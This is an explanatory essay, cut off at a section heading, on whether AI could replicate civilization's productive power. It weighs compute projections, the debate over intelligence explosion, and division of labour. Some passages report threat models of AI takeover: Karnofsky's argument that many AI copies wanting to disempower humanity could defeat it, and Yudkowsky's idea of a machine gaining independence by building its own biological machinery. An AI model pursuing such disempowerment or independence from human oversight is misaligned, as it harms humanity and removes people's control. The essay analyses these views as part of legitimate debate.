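# Can a Machine Replicate the Productive Power of Human Civilization?

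## What is being compared: a mind, computing capacity and a civilization

Collective productive power is what a whole society can make and do with its people, knowledge, equipment and institutions together. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have mostly compared machines' abilities with those of one human. Some forecasters have compared machines with the number of calculations that human brains perform. Whether a machine could match a civilization is a separate question. Some writers, including Magnus Vinding and François Chollet, hold that human power comes more from society than from individual brains. Others reply that a society is made of parts, which engineers can copy, model or automate.

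Making a smartphone shows how much a mind, computing capacity and a civilization differ. The short explainer *Are corporations superintelligent* points out that companies can design every component of a phone because the work splits into many pieces, each small enough for one person to handle. People also have to mine and refine lithium and copper, grow silicon crystals, etch the chips, grind the lenses, write the software, ship parts between continents and run the networks that most of the phone's functions depend on. Even the most gifted engineer could not make a phone alone. A data centre, the warehouse of computers on which AI systems run, cannot make one either unless somebody connects it to people or machines that dig, smelt and assemble.

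Individual intelligence is the ability of one mind to learn, reason and solve problems. Computing capacity is the number of calculations computers can perform per second. Collective productive power draws on both, and also on mines, factories, written records, and the contracts and habits that let strangers coordinate their work.

### Four meanings of "replicate"

People who argue about whether machines will replicate civilization often have different achievements in mind. The least demanding is replacement within the economy, where machines take over human tasks one by one while the rest of the economy goes on. A machine that inspects phone screens as well as a human inspector, and for less money, has succeeded at that task, and it can rely on the work people still do, from running ports to settling lawsuits. Success is a matter of degree, and one would measure progress in hours of human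 work per phone.

Independent operation is a much harder test. Machines must keep a full productive economy running with no human work, though people may have built the factories, mines and power stations they start with. If everyone stopped work on the same day, the economy might run for a year on good machinery, so the test would have to continue until that equipment wore out. Machines would have to keep making phones after the original phone-making machines had broken down, using replacements that other machines had built.

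If the machines must also do without the inheritance, the task becomes rebuilding from little, which means recreating an advanced economy from a small starting stock of equipment. A claim of success is meaningless unless whoever makes it gives the size of that stock, the time taken and the closure reached. Closure is the share of its own parts and materials that a production system can make for itself. A settlement that casts its own beams but imports every chip may have high closure by weight, yet it still depends on the civilization that makes the chips.

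A machine that models the collective represents or predicts its behaviour without doing its work, so it produces no phones. It succeeds if its forecasts come true, such as how many phones will reach the shops when a port closes or the price of cobalt doubles. In *Computational foundations of the human world*, Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues (2026) describe societies as distributed computing systems that turn scattered information into decisions, and they think theoretical computer science could explain a good deal about them. They also concede that nobody has yet found a unified framework leading from individual interactions to the behaviour of the whole, and that the data for much of history are sparse, noisy and biased.

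Success in one sense does not guarantee success in another. Predicting the phone market perfectly is not enough to make a phone, and machines might assemble every phone on Earth without making the market any more predictable. Machines that had rebuilt an economy from very little could presumably also keep it running. But machines that can keep an economy running could not necessarily rebuild it, because maintaining a chip factory is easier than building the first one starting from sand and ore.

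### One person, all brains, an organised collective

Writers have used three yardsticks for a machine's ability, which is a separate matter from what the machine has to achieve. The most familiar is one person. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for a system that performs about as well as the median human on most cognitive tasks. Since existing systems already surpass people at many tasks and fall short at others, the first system to reach the median on all of them will be far above it on many. Even so, the median human cannot design a phone, let alone make one. Reaching the median would matter a great deal for whether machines could replace people within the economy, but it would show very little about whether they could operate independently.

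Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, compared computers with all human brains combined. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he estimated one brain's capacity at 10¹⁶ calculations per second, which he thought was enough to reproduce what each region of the brain does. Rounding the human population up to ten billion gave a total of 10²⁶ calculations per second. He fitted a curve to the price of computing over the twentieth century and projected that $1,000 would buy the capacity of one brain around 2023 and that of the whole human race around 2049.

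The figure for a single brain is a rough estimate. Kurzweil himself gave 10¹⁹ for a detailed simulation (10¹¹ neurons, 10³ connections each, 10² signals a second, 10³ calculations per signal), which is a thousand times more. But because the growth rate itself increases on his curve, a thousandfold underestimate would delay the 2049 date by only about six years. An objection to the projection therefore has to address what he counted rather than how precisely he counted it.

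AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the argument in the book's main text that growth in computer hardware will lead to upheaval. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and the world would spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing. That is a billion times $1,000, so each year's new machines would add 10²⁶ calculations per second, as much as all human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, each year's production would be a billion times that, and Kurzweil placed the "singularity", a profound and disruptive transformation of human capability, at that point. AI Impacts objects that the argument does not link a billionfold surplus to any particular event, or explain why parity in the 2030s would leave the world comparatively undisturbed. Kurzweil did grant that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient" and expected the software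 to come from reverse-engineering the brain. He has also kept to his date. According to the publisher's summary of a later book by Kurzweil, people will connect their brains directly to AI by 2045 and enhance their intelligence a millionfold.

Even if the software arrives too, the sum would still describe ten billion separate minds. *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence* (Pilgrim, Warren and colleagues, 2025) names four resources in which a group exceeds an individual: information from the senses, memory and other internal states, processing, and possible actions. Kurzweil added up only processing. Even for processing, a sum is not quite right, because some of it happens between members and because members cannot freely use what the others have. In the paper's example, a flock of homing pigeons together remembers far more landmarks than any one bird, but one bird cannot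 use what another remembers until a signal passes between them, and signalling takes time and energy and introduces errors. Members may also want different things, or leave the effort to others. The brain-equivalent total doesn't measure any of this, so it would be the same for our society as for one whose members could not communicate.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the organised collective its own category in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, describes his three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A quality superintelligence can manage intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and can be improved by adding members or organising them better. Collectives do best at work that splits into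 parallel parts. The summary gives an example of work that does not: ten people looking for the same fact on the internet will find it only a little sooner than one person would, whereas one person running at ten times the speed would find it in a tenth of the time. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* mentions other methods collectives can use, such as averaging many guesses, comparing answers and adopting the most credible, and pooling information through markets.

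Bostrom defines a collective superintelligence as a system that vastly outperforms, across many very general fields, every collective and every other thinking system that existed in the early twenty-first century. No present company or country qualifies, although he allows that modern humanity might come close by the standards of the Pleistocene. The essay *The other superintelligence* argues that human collectives are already superintelligent, because countries and cultures pursue complex goals that no member knows in full, and no individual can stop them. The disagreement is largely about what the word means. A machine could fall well short of Bostrom's definition and still equal existing society in thinking power. It could also meet the definition without owning physical assets such as mines.

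Genewein and colleagues offer a definition that is closer to a test. They define "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) as a system that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. As an illustration, they say it should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years on a single problem with the technology and learning of 2010, and finish perhaps ten times sooner or better. They limit the experts to 2010 technology because people grow more capable as their tools improve, and a team without such a limit could in principle meet any challenge by first building a superintelligence and giving it the problem. They also consider a stricter definition, under which a system is superintelligent when adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to its performance, but they set it aside as stricter than they need.

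That team is still small compared with an economy. Fifty thousand experts working for ten years spend half a million person-years on one problem. The world's eight billion people live sixteen thousand times as many person-years each year, and those who work spend theirs on millions of different problems at once, most of which nobody has written down. The threshold also concerns thinking, and Genewein and colleagues exclude forecasts about general robotics. A system that passed would have matched a research field or a large corporation at finding answers, which is only part of their work.

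### Language models, agents and ten billion copies

Most current hopes of reaching these bars rest on large language models, AI systems trained on vast amounts of mostly human-written text to generate text. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a document, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. Later stages train it to follow instructions and to solve problems by trial and error. Developers then freeze the numbers. A model in use can write out long chains of reasoning, look things up and operate other software, but it does not normally keep learning on the job as a new employee would.

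An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps by using software, tools or other agents. It may write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. Genewein and colleagues list, among recent results, the translation of a 500,000-line program from one programming language into another in under two weeks. Citing studies from 2025, they also write that models still struggle to make robust decisions in interactive environments. Researchers have begun to fill simulated societies with such agents, which is a possible route to replication in the modelling sense. However, Genewein and colleagues mention these simulators as a source of training data and do not claim that they forecast real societies.

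A trained model is a file, and anyone with enough computers can run many copies of it at once. The number of copies depends on effective compute, Genewein and colleagues' term for the stock of computing hardware adjusted for improvements in the programs that run on it. If a better algorithm gets the same result from a third of the calculations, that has the same effect as tripling the hardware. To estimate how fast effective compute grows, they multiply three yearly rates. Computing per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5, spending on hardware by about 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by about 3.

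1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to ten. Growing tenfold every year for ten years multiplies capacity by 10¹⁰, or ten billion. For every copy that computers can run today, computers in the mid-2030s could run ten billion, which is more than the number of people alive.

Because growth compounds, the result depends heavily on the annual rate and how long it lasts. At fivefold growth a year, the factor after ten years is about ten million, a thousand times smaller than at tenfold growth. If tenfold growth stops after five years, the factor is a hundred thousand. Genewein and colleagues say that each rate is uncertain and that the true product of the rates could be well above or below ten. They also work out a more cautious case, in which investment stops growing so fast and only hardware and algorithms improve. The cost of the computing for a fixed piece of AI work then falls about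 fourfold a year, or a millionfold in ten years, so a job that costs a billion dollars in computing now would cost just under a thousand dollars. The ten billion copies are of today's systems, and more capable successors may each need far more computing. Companies may also use much of the new capacity for research and simulation. Both would leave less computing for running additional copies.

Even ten billion copies could make phones only with the furnaces, lithium and lorries that people already own and choose to connect to them, though the copies could draft every circuit and every contract. Genewein and colleagues accept that such limits apply to research, where artificial scientists would still have to wait for experiments, and to chip-making, which nobody can speed up arbitrarily. The scarcest input limits production in general in the same way.

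The comparison is less clear for organisation. Digital copies can share memories and what they have learned far faster than people can talk, which might spare them much of the communication burden that limits a flock or a firm. But in the report's judgement, it is an open research question whether many nearly identical models gain anything from working together beyond doing many things at once. Today's groups of agents often gain from working in parallel rather than from real specialisation.

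Other facts concern particular places. Hamilton and colleagues observe that the information a society needs for its decisions is almost always scattered through the population, even where a single office makes the decisions. For example, people at a smelter know that its lining has cracked, or that the foreman's repair will hold until Thursday. Without a report from the smelter, ten billion copies know no more about it than one copy does.

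## The argument that human power lies in society, not in brains

Kurzweil's total of 10²⁶ calculations per second measures humanity by its brains. Several writers think this is the wrong measure, because a brain does little without the tools, knowledge and other people around it. Most of them were answering the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine slightly better than people at designing AI designs a better machine, which designs a better one still, until human intelligence is far behind. Their common argument runs roughly as follows:

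1. People achieve little alone.
2. What they do achieve comes from inherited tools, culture and cooperation.
3. A machine that equals or somewhat surpasses one person therefore has only a small part of that power.
4. To have all of it, the machine would have to match society or depend on it.

The fullest version is in Magnus Vinding's book *Reflections on Intelligence* (2016/2024). As Sotala explains in *Disjunctive AI scenarios*, Vinding starts from a common definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. He argues that this ability depends on five kinds of tools, so a good brain is not enough. Cognitive tools are the brain's specialised processes, such as the one that recognises faces. Anatomical tools include vocal cords, and physical tools are ordinary devices. Cultural tools are the language and ideas people learn from others. Societal tools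 are the manufacturers, shops and delivery companies that let someone who could not make a pencil buy a laptop.

Vinding (2017), in *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"*, goes further, seeing no special thing called intelligence, only "tools all the way down". The argument does not require this view, since someone can believe in a general mental ability and still think it is a small part of what it takes to make a laptop. The argument also depends partly on how intelligence is defined. If it means achieving goals, then anything that helps achieve them counts towards it. The critics mainly dispute how much each kind of tool contributes, which is a question of fact.

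### Humans and chimpanzees

Vinding compares thirty humans with thirty chimpanzees to show that people achieve little alone. In a passage that Sotala quotes, he writes that without the knowledge and tools of earlier generations, the two tribes "rule the Earth about equally little". Humans are better at accumulating information, especially through language, but this advantage becomes powerful only when millions of people cooperate.

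Nobody can run this experiment, because every known human tribe already has language and tools that it learned from its ancestors. François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, offered the nearest thing to evidence in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He wrote that children who grow up outside human culture do not develop human intelligence, and that those raised in the wild from their earliest years can no longer acquire language when they return, though he admitted that such cases are scarce. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that the part of the brain that handles sight also develops badly in a child who sees nothing, yet this does not mean that the environment holds everything needed for seeing. Brains faced no evolutionary pressure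 to cope with a childhood without light or without other people, but engineers could perhaps build a mind that needs neither.

A comparison between two humans avoids this difficulty. In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, and Bob, an average American of this century who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob has far more power despite having the worse brain, so the difference must come from what people did between Alice's time and his. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), Vinding similarly argues that early humans presumably had about as much potential to learn science as people have now, but no culture that could teach it to them.

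Yudkowsky's main objection is that the argument, if it worked, would also show that humans cannot do much more than chimpanzees. The smartest chimpanzees do not build rockets, but it does not follow that no human will walk on the Moon. Chimpanzees also have an environment and others to learn from, but something about human brains let humans make more of both.

The two sides explain different things. Brains explain why humans built a civilization and chimpanzees did not, while inheritance explains why Bob is more powerful than Alice. Vinding accepts much of the point about brains, since he says humans have "by far the most cultural brain of all". But that is a problem for him, because if a fairly modest difference between the brains of two primates was enough to start a civilization, a further difference might start something just as large.

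Vinding answers that this step cannot happen twice. He calls the move from no symbolic language to modern physics, or from no cumulative technology to modern industry, a "zero-to-one" change, after which only extension is possible. Astronomers already predict the planets' motion very accurately, so a better mind could predict it only slightly better. Vinding also quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who says that physics lets people work out limits even on a computer built around an entire star.

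However, extension can still achieve a great deal. Europeans in 1517 had symbolic language and improved on their ancestors' technology, so by Vinding's standard they had already taken the step. Yet, as Yudkowsky says, nobody then could have recognised from an air conditioner's design that it would cool a house, because nobody knew how temperature depends on pressure. Vinding may be right that fewer such surprises remain in basic science, but working out the limits of a star-sized computer does not bring anyone closer to building one. The zero-to-one argument gives some reason to think that people could understand what very capable machines were doing, but much less reason to think that the machines could not outproduce them.

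### What a machine would inherit

Almost everyone agrees that modern achievements depend on inherited tools, culture and cooperation, but people disagree about whether a machine would inherit them too. In a comment on Sotala's essay, the AI researcher Kosoy notes that an advanced AI would begin with all the knowledge humanity has accumulated. This is already partly true of language models, whose training text includes a large share of what people have published.

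Grace accepts this, and her best guess is that AI systems will be better than people both at extracting information from humanity's stockpile and at coordinating. But reading is only one way to inherit. People also copy habits from one another, and they receive objects that embody what their makers knew. Whoever owns a factory benefits from the thinking of the engineers who designed it, though the owner may have no written account of that thinking. (Vinding holds that most economic know-how is unwritten, while Sotala expects sensors and larger datasets to capture much of it.)

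Power also depends on a person's position in society. Someone who cannot be employed, own property or sign a contract gets much less out of a modern economy than someone of equal ability who can. Grace points out that people may refuse machines these rights. That would limit only what machines are allowed to do, and a government or company could lift the limit without making the machines more intelligent.

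A linguist and a biologist at the University of Western Australia have applied the argument to language models. *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (Rodriguez Louro and Rodger, 2026) calls it a "category error" to compare AI with human intelligence as if the two competed on the same terms. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger say that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective, whereas AI systems process information in isolation and do not cooperate or negotiate meaning. They also doubt that the inheritance is as large as it looks, because around 80 percent of online content is in ten languages, although people speak more than 7,000.

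The language figures limit Kosoy's point, but probably more for some kinds of work than others. A farmer's knowledge of a particular valley may exist only in a language that is almost absent from the internet, while a manual for chip-making equipment is unlikely to. The claim about isolation fits a chatbot answering one person better than AI agents, which can already pass work to one another. Whether a machine needs lived experience depends on the job. It can solder a phone without any idea of what a call from home means to someone, but it might need some idea of that to decide which phones to make.

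### One machine or a population of them

Chollet says that a scientist's individual thinking may matter no more to a discovery than a single transistor matters to a chip. Crivello quotes this comparison in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* and disagrees with it. Grace makes a similar argument to Chollet's, using the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. About a hundred thousand people worked on it for several years, and it did not finish quickly once the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann joined. She says that anyone who expects a machine somewhat smarter than a person to produce still better weapons by itself is wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand. In her view, being twice as smart as everyone else gives a person a larger share of the technology that everyone can buy, rather than technology that is twice as good.

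Chollet argued that if brains were decisive, people with exceptional IQs would already have taken over the world. Yudkowsky answers that even Einstein's brain was only somewhat better than other people's, not a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster. Human brains are so alike, he argues, that the differences between them reveal little about what a very different mind could do. His example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. No human could reinvent the strategy of Go alone and then beat the masters, but the program did so in three days. However, it learned inside a computer, where games are quick to play and the rules never change, while a machine learning to run a steelworks would have to wait for the steel to be made to see the results of each attempt.

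Vinding suspects that there is less room for improvement above the best humans than people imagine, and he also uses a game to argue this. On the Elo scale, where the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts their results, a beginner scores about 300 and the highest human rating is 2882. Estimates put the best possible machine near 3600. The gap between a beginner and the best human is therefore more than three times the gap between the best human and that machine. But by Vinding's own figures, a player 700 points behind wins only about 1.5 percent of the time, so a machine may have little room to improve on the best humans and still win almost every game against them.

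Crivello and Yudkowsky also doubt that a group is as capable as the sum of its members. Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, once beat thousands of people who, led by four chess masters, chose their moves together in an online forum. Crivello mentions an experiment in which 1.2 million people jointly played a Pokémon video game and took 394 hours to finish it, while a child can finish it in about 25. He also says that the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol drew about a megawatt, as much as 50,000 human brains at 20 watts each, and he doubts that 50,000 people could have beaten it.

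These cases show that adding people can be a poor way to add ability. But neither game divides well among many people. One player can choose every move in a game of chess, and the Pokémon players were all trying to steer the same character. On such tasks, one excellent mind may beat a crowd, as in Bostrom's account of collective superintelligence. The social argument is about work that does divide, such as making a phone, where thousands of people each make a part that the others could not. The games are not evidence against the success of crowds at that kind of work.

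Crivello also argues that a single exceptional person can advance science for everybody, as Einstein did while working in a patent office, without the time and colleagues that better-placed physicists had. On this view, a few exceptional machines could greatly speed up science even if they were useless at everything else. That may well be true of ideas, but it is less true of applying them, since it takes an industry to build a satellite navigation system that uses the theory Einstein published alone.

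The most direct reply to the third step is that there could be many machines. Yudkowsky says he cannot see what the word "individual" adds to Chollet's argument, because from outside it makes little difference whether a system consists of one agent or a hundred, as long as it pursues its goals coherently. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky argues that the computers used to train the first human-level system could then run up to hundreds of millions of copies of it for a year. He writes that if something with human-like skills wants to disempower humanity and has a population comparable to humanity's, "we've got a civilization-level problem". The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in its introduction to an interview with him, describes a population of tens or hundreds of billions that would do most of the world's thinking.

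This reply succeeds against any version of the argument based on a single mind. If a human-level machine has one hundred-thousandth of the ability of the Manhattan Project, a hundred thousand copies might have all of it, depending on how well they could divide the work and what equipment they had. Vinding's thought experiment applies to the copies too, because without tools they would be like a very large tribe. They would at least have humanity's written knowledge, which his thirty humans do not.

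Karnofsky is also arguing about conflict, and winning a conflict doesn't require the ability to run an economy. An army can stop a country's factories without being able to operate them. So even if he is right that such a population could defeat humanity, it might be unable to produce what humanity had produced.

### Intel and the speed of improvement

One objection is that a machine that lacked society's power might still acquire it by improving itself. In a 2010 essay that Vinding quotes in his book excerpt *When Machines Improve Machines*, Naam replied that self-improving superintelligences already exist. They are groups of people working with software and large stores of knowledge, such as the chip-maker Intel. Intel's teams use computers to design the next processor, which then makes the computers faster. Faster computers allow more sophisticated simulations and let software do more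 of the design work on the processor after that. This had not caused an intelligence explosion, and Naam observed that Intel's growth had slowed as the company became larger. Vinding adds that even Intel is a tiny part of the world economy and depends entirely on the rest.

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang took a similar view in "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter" (*The New Yorker*, 2021). According to Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, the essay examines the worry that programs will design better versions of themselves without end. In *Until Its Time Comes*, de Vries reports Chiang's thesis that such self-improvement takes place in human civilization as a whole, not in individuals. De Vries mostly agrees but thinks one of Chiang's assumptions undermines the essay.

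Yudkowsky does not accept that familiar feedback loops show how unfamiliar ones will behave. Neutrons in a nuclear weapon also form a feedback loop, and it runs far faster than one that passes through a company's design department. Intel's history cannot show whether faster thinkers would speed up progress, because the computers in Naam's loop became much faster while the engineers did not. Intel's progress would have been gradual whether it was limited by the engineers' thinking or by factories, energy or customers, but faster thinkers would make a large difference only in the first case.

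Vinding expects the second. He says that with a million times as many agents writing software, hardware production and energy would soon become the limits. Chollet argues more generally, in the interview clip *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, that self-improvement is real but that improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster and have computers but no new physical experiments. He guesses that progress might then be only fifty times faster, which he would still call a lot.

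A simple calculation shows what that guess assumes. Suppose that thinking takes up a share *s* of the time a project needs, that the remaining steps cannot go any faster, and that no two steps overlap. If thinking becomes a thousand times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/1000).

For a project to go fifty times faster, thinking must take up about 98 percent of its time. At 90 percent the project goes about ten times faster, and at 50 percent barely twice as fast. Software research may be near the top of this range, but building a power station surely is not.

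Chollet went further, claiming that civilization's self-improvement has so far produced only "measurably linear progress". Linear progress adds the same amount each decade, while exponential progress adds the same percentage. His evidence was that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, and that medicine has improved at a steady pace for decades. Yudkowsky thinks world economic output plainly refutes the claim of linear progress, and Crivello points to the growth of population and of output per person over the last few centuries. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who agreed with parts of the essay, also disagrees with Chollet here. In his view, science is accelerating because it uses its own results. For example, computer simulations help physicists, and quantum physics helps engineers build computers. He adds that even a simulated population of average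 humans would speed up discovery if it were larger and faster than the real one.

Much of this disagreement is about what to count. Economic output can be measured and has clearly grown exponentially, but there is no agreed unit for the importance of discoveries. On recent science, Yudkowsky broadly agrees with Chollet, though he blames bureaucracy. The economic record is also less favourable to an explosion than it first looks. World output grew by more than 5 percent a year in the 1960s and by about 3 percent in the 2010s, so its doubling time rose from about 14 years to about 23. This happened while computers were surpassing people at more and more kinds of calculation, which is some evidence for Vinding's view. But growth has also sped up sharply in the past, as Vinding acknowledges, including during the industrial revolution. Machines could not do most of an engineer's thinking during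 either the slowdown or the earlier acceleration.

### Not quickly, or not ever

The argument is strongest against the idea that a single system could become overwhelmingly powerful in a short time. People are weak in isolation and one mind contributes little, which gives reason to doubt that a single system could become so powerful. The bottlenecks give reason to doubt that it could happen quickly. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad gives a different objection to the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that it rests on growth assumptions that its defenders have not adequately supported. His argument leaves the claim unproven but does not show that it is false.

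If we allow any number of machines and any length of time, most of this argument no longer applies. The weakness of a lone mind does not matter when a billion minds work together, and a slow process can still finish. The second premise, that people's power comes from tools, culture and cooperation, still stands. It implies that machines would need these things too, but not that they cannot get them. To show that machines could never replicate civilization's productive power, the argument would need a further premise, that some essential part of society is permanently closed to them.

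Of these writers, Rodriguez Louro and Rodger make the strongest claim about the limits of machines, saying there is no evidence that machines can take part in collective, embodied and ethical thinking. But they also write "until machines can", which leaves open whether machines ever will. Vinding, in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, says that such a future could emerge gradually over decades or even centuries. Chollet wrote that civilization may eventually produce artificial brains more intelligent than a single human. Grace says her argument does not rule out great progress by AI systems that are together more capable than a large number of people.

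The last step, that a machine must match society or depend on it, also leaves open that a dependent machine could be powerful. Kosoy observes that some people hold vastly more power than others within the same society, and that a machine might too. The dependence might not last, either. Sotala imagines machines that at first do best by trading with people. To a digital mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a human, an hour's work by a human would feel like a wait of about six weeks, so it would prefer to hire another digital mind. Sotala concedes that it might as well still order manufactured goods from people. Yudkowsky suggests that a machine could also avoid relying on society by learning to design proteins well enough to build its own biological machinery. That would remove much of the dependence, but his example assumes that the machine has this ability.

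The argument's relevance depends on which of the four meanings of replicating civilization is at stake. It does not count against replacement within the economy, where each machine relies on society just as each worker does. Grace expects AI systems by default to sell their work into the economy rather than build up a separate stock of knowledge. The argument also has little bearing on modelling, because a forecaster can predict the price of copper without owning a mine.

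According to this argument, machines operating independently would have to perform all the functions that people now perform for one another, and matching one person on every test would not show that they could. But they could start with the factories and power stations that people had built, so they would already have much of the inheritance. The argument is strongest against the claim that machines could rebuild from little, because they would then lack the equipment that made Bob more powerful than Alice. They would still have an advantage over Alice, who had no library, but its size depends on how much a written description of a furnace helps someone who has never built one.

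## Division of labour among people and among copies of a machine

A hundred thousand copies of a human-level machine could match the Manhattan Project only if they divided the work about as well as its staff did. Division of labour means splitting production into tasks for different specialists. People specialise partly because nobody lives long enough to learn every trade. Copies of a machine may each know all the trades already, so they may benefit only from working in parallel, not from specialising.

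### Why specialists make more

Adam Smith opened *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) with a workshop that made pins. One man drew out the wire, another straightened it, and others cut it, sharpened it and fitted the head, with about eighteen operations in all. Ten men, some of whom did two or three of these jobs, made more than 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. Smith reckoned that a man working alone, without training in the trade, could not have made twenty a day and might not have made one. By that estimate, the workshop made at least 240 times as many pins per man. Some of that difference comes from training, because ten trained pin-makers working separately would surely have made more than twenty each.

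Smith gave three reasons why dividing labour raises output. First, workers get faster with practice. A blacksmith who had never made nails could make two or three hundred bad ones a day, whereas Smith had seen boys who had never done any other work make over 2,300. Second, specialists save the time that others lose in switching tools. Third, people who do one simple job all day are likely to think of a machine that would do it for them. Smith thought the size of the market limits how far labour can be divided, because a village that buys a few hundred pins a year cannot keep ten pin-makers busy.

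In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones gave another reason to specialise. As knowledge accumulates, each generation of inventors has more to learn before it can add anything. They can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for inventing, or learn a narrower field, which makes them depend on teammates who know the rest. Jones found in American patent records that inventors' age at first patent, specialisation and team size all rose over time. Specialisation and teamwork were also greater in fields with more to learn.

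Research papers show a similar change. Stefan Wuchty, Jones and Brian Uzzi examined 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents for *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (2007). Between 1955 and 2000, the average science or engineering paper went from 1.9 authors to 3.5. Work by teams also received more citations than work by individuals, and the gap widened. Expensive equipment probably explains some of the shift to teams, but most social scientists do not need it, and the share of social science papers with more than one author also rose, from about 18 percent to 52 percent.

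### How large a team should be

Members of a team have to tell one another what they are doing, check one another's work and fit the pieces together. The time and resources they spend on this are the coordination cost. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1992) that this cost limits specialisation more often than the size of the market does. In a simple version of their model, each worker in a team of *n* people produces

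*y* = *A*·*n*^θ − λ·*n*^β.

*A* is what one person would produce alone if coordination cost nothing. The exponent θ measures how much specialisation helps. At θ = 0.5, for example, doubling the team raises each member's output by 41 percent before any costs. The cost of coordination is λ for a team of one, and β determines how fast it rises as the team grows. If β is larger than θ, the cost eventually overtakes the benefit, so there is a best size. At that size, the benefit of a slightly larger team equals its extra cost:

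θ*A*·*n*^(θ−1) = λβ·*n*^(β−1).

Dividing both sides by λβ·*n*^(θ−1) gives *n*^(β−θ) = θ*A*/λβ, and therefore

*n* = (θ*A*/λβ)^(1/(β−θ)).

If *A* = 10, θ = 0.5, β = 1 and λ = 1, the best team has 5² = 25 members and each produces 10 × 5 − 25 = 25. If λ falls to 0.1, the best team has 50² = 2,500 members and each produces 10 × 50 − 250 = 250. Cutting the output lost to coordination at any given team size to a tenth therefore makes the best team a hundred times larger and its members ten times as productive. These numbers are only an illustration, and the size of the effect depends heavily on the exponents. With β = 2, the same fall in λ would roughly double output per worker.

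In both teams, coordination uses up half of what the members could otherwise have produced. At the best size, that share is always θ/β, however small λ becomes. A company that spends half its time in meetings may therefore be the best size.

β = 1 describes a team in which each member has to deal with all *n* − 1 others. The number of pairs is *n*(*n* − 1)/2, which is 300 for a team of 25 and over three million for a team of 2,500. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of an operating system at IBM, used this count in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) to help explain why adding people to a late software project makes it later. Large organisations avoid most of these conversations with managers, standard parts and written rules, and economies also use prices.

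In Becker and Murphy's model, specialisation also depends on general knowledge, which raises *A*. With the exponents above, doubling *A* makes the best team four times as large, so a society that learns more has reason to divide its work more finely. This fits Jones's patent records.

### De Prony's tables and Babbage's engine

In the 1790s, the French government wanted new tables of logarithms and trigonometric functions to go with its decimal system of measurement. Gaspard de Prony, the engineer in charge, read Smith's account of the pin workshop and decided to manufacture logarithms the same way. The English mathematician Charles Babbage described the arrangement in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832). Five or six leading mathematicians chose the formulas, and seven or eight competent ones used them to calculate starting values. Sixty to eighty people filled in the tables,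 using only addition and subtraction. According to Babbage, nine-tenths of these people knew no other arithmetic, and they usually made fewer mistakes than those who knew more.

They could work this way because of the method of differences. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 are 3, 5, 7 and 9 apart, and each gap is 2 larger than the one before. Anyone who has the first square, the first gap and the number 2 can continue the table indefinitely by addition alone. Adding 2 to the gap of 3 gives the next gap, 5, and adding 5 to 4 gives the next square, 9. Logarithms do not follow such a simple pattern, but a pattern of this kind approximates them closely enough over a short stretch of the table. The mathematicians supplied new starting values for each stretch.

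Babbage saw that a machine could do work that consisted only of addition. In his Difference Engine, columns of toothed wheels held the numbers, and a turn of the handle added each column to the next. The engine would have replaced the largest of de Prony's groups but not the mathematicians. Babbage began building it in the 1820s with government money, but he quarrelled with his engineer, lost his funding and never finished it. In 1991 the Science Museum in London used his drawings to build a working version of the calculating part of a later design.

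Babbage planned to have a machine replace human mental labour within the economy. De Prony had already divided the calculation until most of it needed no judgement, so the machine could take over most of the labour without being nearly as intelligent as a mathematician. The work of a group can be easier to mechanise than the work of its most capable members. But the people who chose the formulas were still needed, and Babbage needed a workshop, money and working relationships as well as a good design to build the machine.

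Babbage noticed another advantage of dividing work, which Smith had left out. A manufacturer who splits up a job can pay for exactly the skill each step needs. Someone who made the whole pin would need enough skill for the hardest step and would earn a skilled wage even while doing the easiest.

### What copies have to gain

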